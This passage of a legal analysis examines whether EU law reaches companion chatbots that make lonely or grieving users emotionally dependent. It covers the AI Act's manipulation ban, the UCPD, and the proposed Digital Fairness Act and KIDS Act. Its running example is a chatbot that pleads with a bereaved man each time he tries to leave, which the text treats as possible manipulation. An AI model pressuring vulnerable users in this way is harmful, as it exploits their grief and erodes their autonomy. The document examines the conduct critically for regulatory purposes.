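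That bar now looks lower. Krook relied partly on Parliament's 2023 draft, whereas the Guidelines interpret the final Act and do not require intent to manipulate. A regulator also need not wait for a death, and a plausible causal link is enough. Krook mentions a loose precedent, the British inquest into the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. Pinterest and Instagram had recommended her more than 20,000 images and videos related to depression and self-harm, and the coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The inquest does not bind an EU regulator, but it suggests that an official inquiry can assess cumulative effects.

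Causation probably remains the weakest part of the 45-year-old's case. Grief alone can make people sleep badly and avoid their friends. Even if his chat log prevents the company from treating his grief as an unforeseeable outside factor under paragraph 96, the regulator would still have to link his decline to the pleading. It would help to show that he got worse after the messages began, or that other users who received them declined similarly.

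Boine would have dropped the harm requirement, because most documented harms from AI companions are hard to measure. That would remove this obstacle, but companies could then face the Act's highest fines even for manipulation with trivial effects.

She nevertheless believes that the present ban already covers Replika and similar apps. Her evidence of significant harm includes users who tried to kill themselves after an update ended Replika's romantic interactions, and a British man who tried to assassinate the Queen. The suicide attempts fit the ban less easily because they followed the removal of a feature. A regulator would have to argue that earlier manipulation had created the dependence that made the update so dangerous, which is possible but makes the causal chain longer.

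### The enforcement record

DIGILAW and BEUC report no case in which a regulator applied Article 5 to a companion chatbot, and neither does Boine. The closest action they describe is the EUR 5 million fine that the Italian data protection authority imposed on Luka, the company behind Replika, in May 2025. The authority acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages properly. Those findings do not settle whether Replika manipulates adults.

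The lack of reported cases is weak evidence about the strength of a claim. Neither work is a survey of enforcement, and fines under Article 5 became possible only in August 2025. An investigation into gradual psychological harm would also take time, and the regulator would probably need chat logs and internal test results that only the company has.

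## Consumer law and proposals to close the gap

Consumer law gives the 45-year-old another possible claim, and a regulator enforcing it would not have to prove significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) is the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. It covers what a company does before, during and after a sale, and binds companies outside the EU that target consumers inside it. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, and recital 29 describes them as complementary to its bans. Unlike the AI Act, the UCPD also entitles consumers harmed by an unfair practice to remedies such as compensation or an end to the contract.

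### How the UCPD treats vulnerability

Under the UCPD's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence, meaning the care and honesty a consumer can reasonably expect, and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Regulators normally judge this by the average consumer, whom the law assumes to be "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Such a consumer would presumably log off even if a chatbot pleaded with them to stay. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a law firm's overview, criticises this standard for ignoring how people actually behave online.

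Under Article 5(3), the regulator considers the average member of a particular group when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of that group. The group must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the effect must be one the trader could reasonably have foreseen. Article 5(3) does not prohibit anything by itself, so a company that targets a vulnerable group may still escape liability if the group's average member would have resisted.

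Loneliness and grief are missing from this list too. But in its 2021 guidance on the UCPD, the European Commission calls vulnerability dynamic and situational, and does not limit it to the characteristics in Article 5(3). The Commission reads the UCPD's list broadly and the AI Act's list narrowly, perhaps partly because the AI Act's fines are much higher. On the broad reading, lonely users of a companion app could count as a vulnerable group, particularly if the company advertises to lonely people. This would be harder to argue for a general-purpose assistant, whose lonely users are a scattered minority.

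British guidance is more explicit. Business Companion, a website that explains trading law to businesses, lists loneliness and social isolation among the causes of situational vulnerability and mentions bereavement and divorce. The guidance has no legal force in the EU, but it shows that consumer law can recognise these states without first placing people in a social group.

The bereaved man's best argument under the UCPD probably comes from its rules on aggressive practices. Article 9(c) directs regulators to consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. His sister's death fits that description well. The company could answer that no employee read about the death, and a court would have to decide whether a company "knows" what its software has stored. The regulator would also have to show harassment, coercion or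 undue influence that significantly impaired his freedom of choice. Repeated pleading might qualify as undue influence.

The UCPD's blacklist of practices that are always unfair bans a trader from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they do not buy. That wording does not cover a chatbot that pleads with a user by saying it will be lonely, though the plea plays on the same guilt.

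The UCPD requires a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy, pay for or keep a product. The upgrade to a more expensive subscription clearly qualifies. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, continuing to use a service also counts, which could include the nights when he gave up trying to leave. Counting those nights would ease a problem with the manipulation ban, under which a strict court might count only the upgrade. However, the guidance does not bind courts, and his withdrawal from his friends is not a transactional decision on any reading.

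### What the Replika fine did and did not decide

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, which develops the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to emotionally vulnerable people. Two years later it fined Luka on narrower privacy grounds. Data protection law applied to Replika, but the authority did not decide the main question of whether its design makes adults emotionally dependent or pushes them into paying.

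Privacy law could help the 45-year-old if a company used what he wrote about his sister without a valid legal basis. But the company could make its data processing lawful without changing the pleading.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the UCPD and apply directly in every member state 12 months after its entry into force. Its explanatory memorandum refers to consumers' mental and physical wellbeing as well as their economic interests, and acknowledges that the UCPD predates the attention economy. The proposal is not yet law. On 12 November the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted that Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions.

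The Commission's proposal keeps disability, age and credulity in the vulnerability test in Article 5(3) and adds any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that these words come from the UCPD's rule on aggressive practices. They do not name any emotional state, but a recent death in the family is an obvious misfortune, so the 45-year-old would have a strong claim to count as vulnerable.

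Loneliness is less certain to qualify. It may be a "circumstance", but many lonely people make sound decisions, and a regulator would have to show that the particular user's loneliness was serious enough to impair his judgement. Emotional dependence might be easier to include, because the term itself comes close to meaning impaired judgement. The phrase does not require the circumstance to predate the product, so the man who started with recipes could rely on it too.

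*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this change for recognising that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age and disability. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, by Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the civil liberties network European Digital Rights, is more critical. One of its headings reads "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough", and it counts loneliness, exhaustion and emotional distress among the states that can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Both views have some basis. The new wording is broader than the text of the UCPD, but the 2021 guidance did not require this level of seriousness, so a lonely user might find the new test harder to meet than the old one as the Commission now interprets it.

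The proposal's rules on interface design may help the 45-year-old more than its definition of vulnerability. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from using an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An annex adds ten practices that would always be unfair. One, as Domínguez de Olazábal describes it, is repeatedly trying to make people reverse their decisions. Pleading with a user each time they try to leave looks very much like that, and the regulator would not have to show that the user was grieving. The company might object that a generated message is conversation and not interface design, or that ending a chat is not the kind of decision the rule protects. The second objection would be harder to sustain because Article 3(3) of the proposal expressly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision.

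Article 17, on addictive design, covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. According to a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), those AI interactions are ones in which a system simulates a personal relationship to keep people engaged. For adults, the main obligation is to provide an off switch.

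An off switch works better for autoplay than for a companion. The 45-year-old might want to stop the pleading and keep the conversation, but if the switch removes everything that feels like a relationship, he probably won't use it. People who are already dependent also seem the least likely to use it. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered disabling such features by default but rejected the idea, partly because it was concerned about business models and consumers' experience. Yet in the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies will use the switch as a defence when the underlying feature is manipulative, and wants the legislature to clarify how Article 17 relates to the general prohibitions.

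Article 13 would also ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Article 12 would restrict personalised advertising that is aimed at minors or based on sensitive categories of data. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but Article 12 does not contain one. An advertisement aimed at a man because he is grieving would therefore have to be assessed under the general rules.

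If the proposal becomes law, it will apply alongside the AI Act. References to the UCPD in other EU legislation would become references to the new regulation, so the link in recital 29 would remain. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements across the EU, close to the AI Act's 7%. A regulator that could apply either law might well use consumer law, because it would not have to connect the chatbot to months of psychological decline.

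Some critics reject the rules on addictive design. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction and that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement. It asks whether a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use would also make books and television addictive. "Excessive" is vague, since four hours a night may seriously harm some people and not others. But a consumer law can restrict pressure on people without diagnosing them, as the existing rules on aggressive selling do. The German government objected in October that the need for a regulation is insufficiently proven. It would prefer to amend the UCPD.

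### A stricter rule for minors

The Commission has been willing to regulate children's emotional dependence directly, and proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), that proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Article 14 of the KIDS Act would apply to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess risks before launch, and all but the smallest companies would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. The 16-year-old in the earlier example would benefit,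 but the 45-year-old would do so only if a company changed its product for everyone.

Roeingh doubts that providers can reliably tell attachment from dependence. A child may confide in the same companion chatbot every day without harm, while messages that seem innocent individually can gradually draw another child away from friends. The proposal restricts the reuse of a minor's earlier conversations because memory can deepen a harmful pattern, but it makes an exception for safety. A chatbot with no record of a child's suicidal thoughts last night may miss a warning today. Any similar rule for adults would face the same trade-off, and a bereaved adult might also be distressed by having to tell the chatbot repeatedly that his sister had died.

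### Amending the ban, revising the Guidelines or adding a duty of care

The most direct remedy would be to amend Article 5(1)(b). Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Commission cannot extend the list itself, so an amendment would need new legislation, as did the two prohibitions added in 2026.

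The effect would depend on the drafting. If the legislature added only loneliness and grief, the exploitation ban would cover the bereaved man but not the man who became dependent after asking for recipes. Parliament's old word "including" could cover both, but would make the ban's scope less certain. The phrase about a grave misfortune or circumstance could be a reasonable compromise, since consumer law already uses it. With any of these changes, the 45-year-old would no longer need to show that the chatbot had impaired his ability to make an informed decision. A regulator would still have to prove material distortion and significant harm, and causation would be as hard to prove as before.

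The Commission could revise the Guidelines much sooner, because that requires no legislation. It could withdraw the sentence on loneliness and accept that a purely social situation may be enough. That might help an isolated widow. But the 45-year-old had a job and friends when he began, so he would still struggle to identify a specific social situation unless the Commission adopted something like Galli and Novelli's reading. Changes to the passages on the manipulation ban would help him more. The Commission could write that emotional dependence can itself be a significant harm, and give repeated pleading as an example of a manipulative technique. His claim would then be considerably stronger, though a court could still disagree with the Guidelines.

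A duty of care would require providers to act before anyone is harmed. The European Policy Centre (EPC), a Brussels think tank, proposed one for emotionally sensitive uses of AI in April 2026. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* also warns that chatbots often initiate intimate relationships with users. Such a duty could require companies to test for dependence before launch, monitor for it afterwards and let people leave without urging them to stay. It could cover both the bereaved man and the recipe user, because it would depend on how people use the product. But it would be weaker than a ban in one respect, since a company that had taken reasonable care might not be liable even if the 45-year-old became seriously dependent.

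Consumer law could also close the gap through its existing general test. A DSA Observatory policy brief (2026) proposes treating the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of professional diligence, and widening the definition of commercial practices to include all the influences, designs and interactions that people meet online. These changes would probably cover the 45-year-old, even for conversations that never led to a payment. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls for a new definition of the "average consumer", which would help him if it recognised that an average consumer can be tired, sad and persuaded to stay.

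### The case against a wider ban

Many people say that companion chatbots help them. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The survey had no control group and the experiments were short, so neither shows how relying on a companion for a year affects someone. Still, if the threat of large fines led companies to turn away lonely adults, some would lose a source of comfort, and others might move to less careful services.

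Supporters of a wider ban can reply that it would not prohibit comfort. Article 5 applies only where there is both material distortion and significant harm, and a chatbot can comfort a grieving user without pressing them to continue the conversation. This is a good legal argument, but it may not reassure a cautious company, which cannot be sure in advance whether a regulator will attribute a user's decline to its chatbot. The company might prefer to stop the chatbot from discussing grief at all.

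A more serious objection, given the size of the fines, is that a provider cannot easily tell ordinary sadness from a state that impairs judgement. Adding loneliness could also weaken the protection of children and disabled people, because a category that includes nearly everyone does little to help regulators decide whom to protect first. A gravity threshold would partly answer these objections, but it would lead to new disputes, probably with expert witnesses on how badly a particular person was grieving.

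Trying to avoid exploiting lonely users could also harm their privacy, because a company might try to detect them by drawing sensitive inferences from private conversations. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), from the data policy think tank CIPL, criticises special rules for vulnerable groups as redundant and harmful to privacy. The Digital Fairness Act partly avoids this problem, because Articles 12 and 13 do not oblige traders to process extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. But a rule that depends on what a company knows also gives it a reason not to check whether users are vulnerable, even when checking might reveal that someone needs help.

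These objections are strongest against adding loneliness to Article 5(1)(b) and much weaker against rules on specific conduct. A company does not need to know who is lonely to obey a ban on pleading with users who try to leave, and it can check its product before launch. Such a ban would protect the 45-year-old from the messages that kept him awake, but it would not help someone who became dependent on a chatbot that was simply warm and always available.
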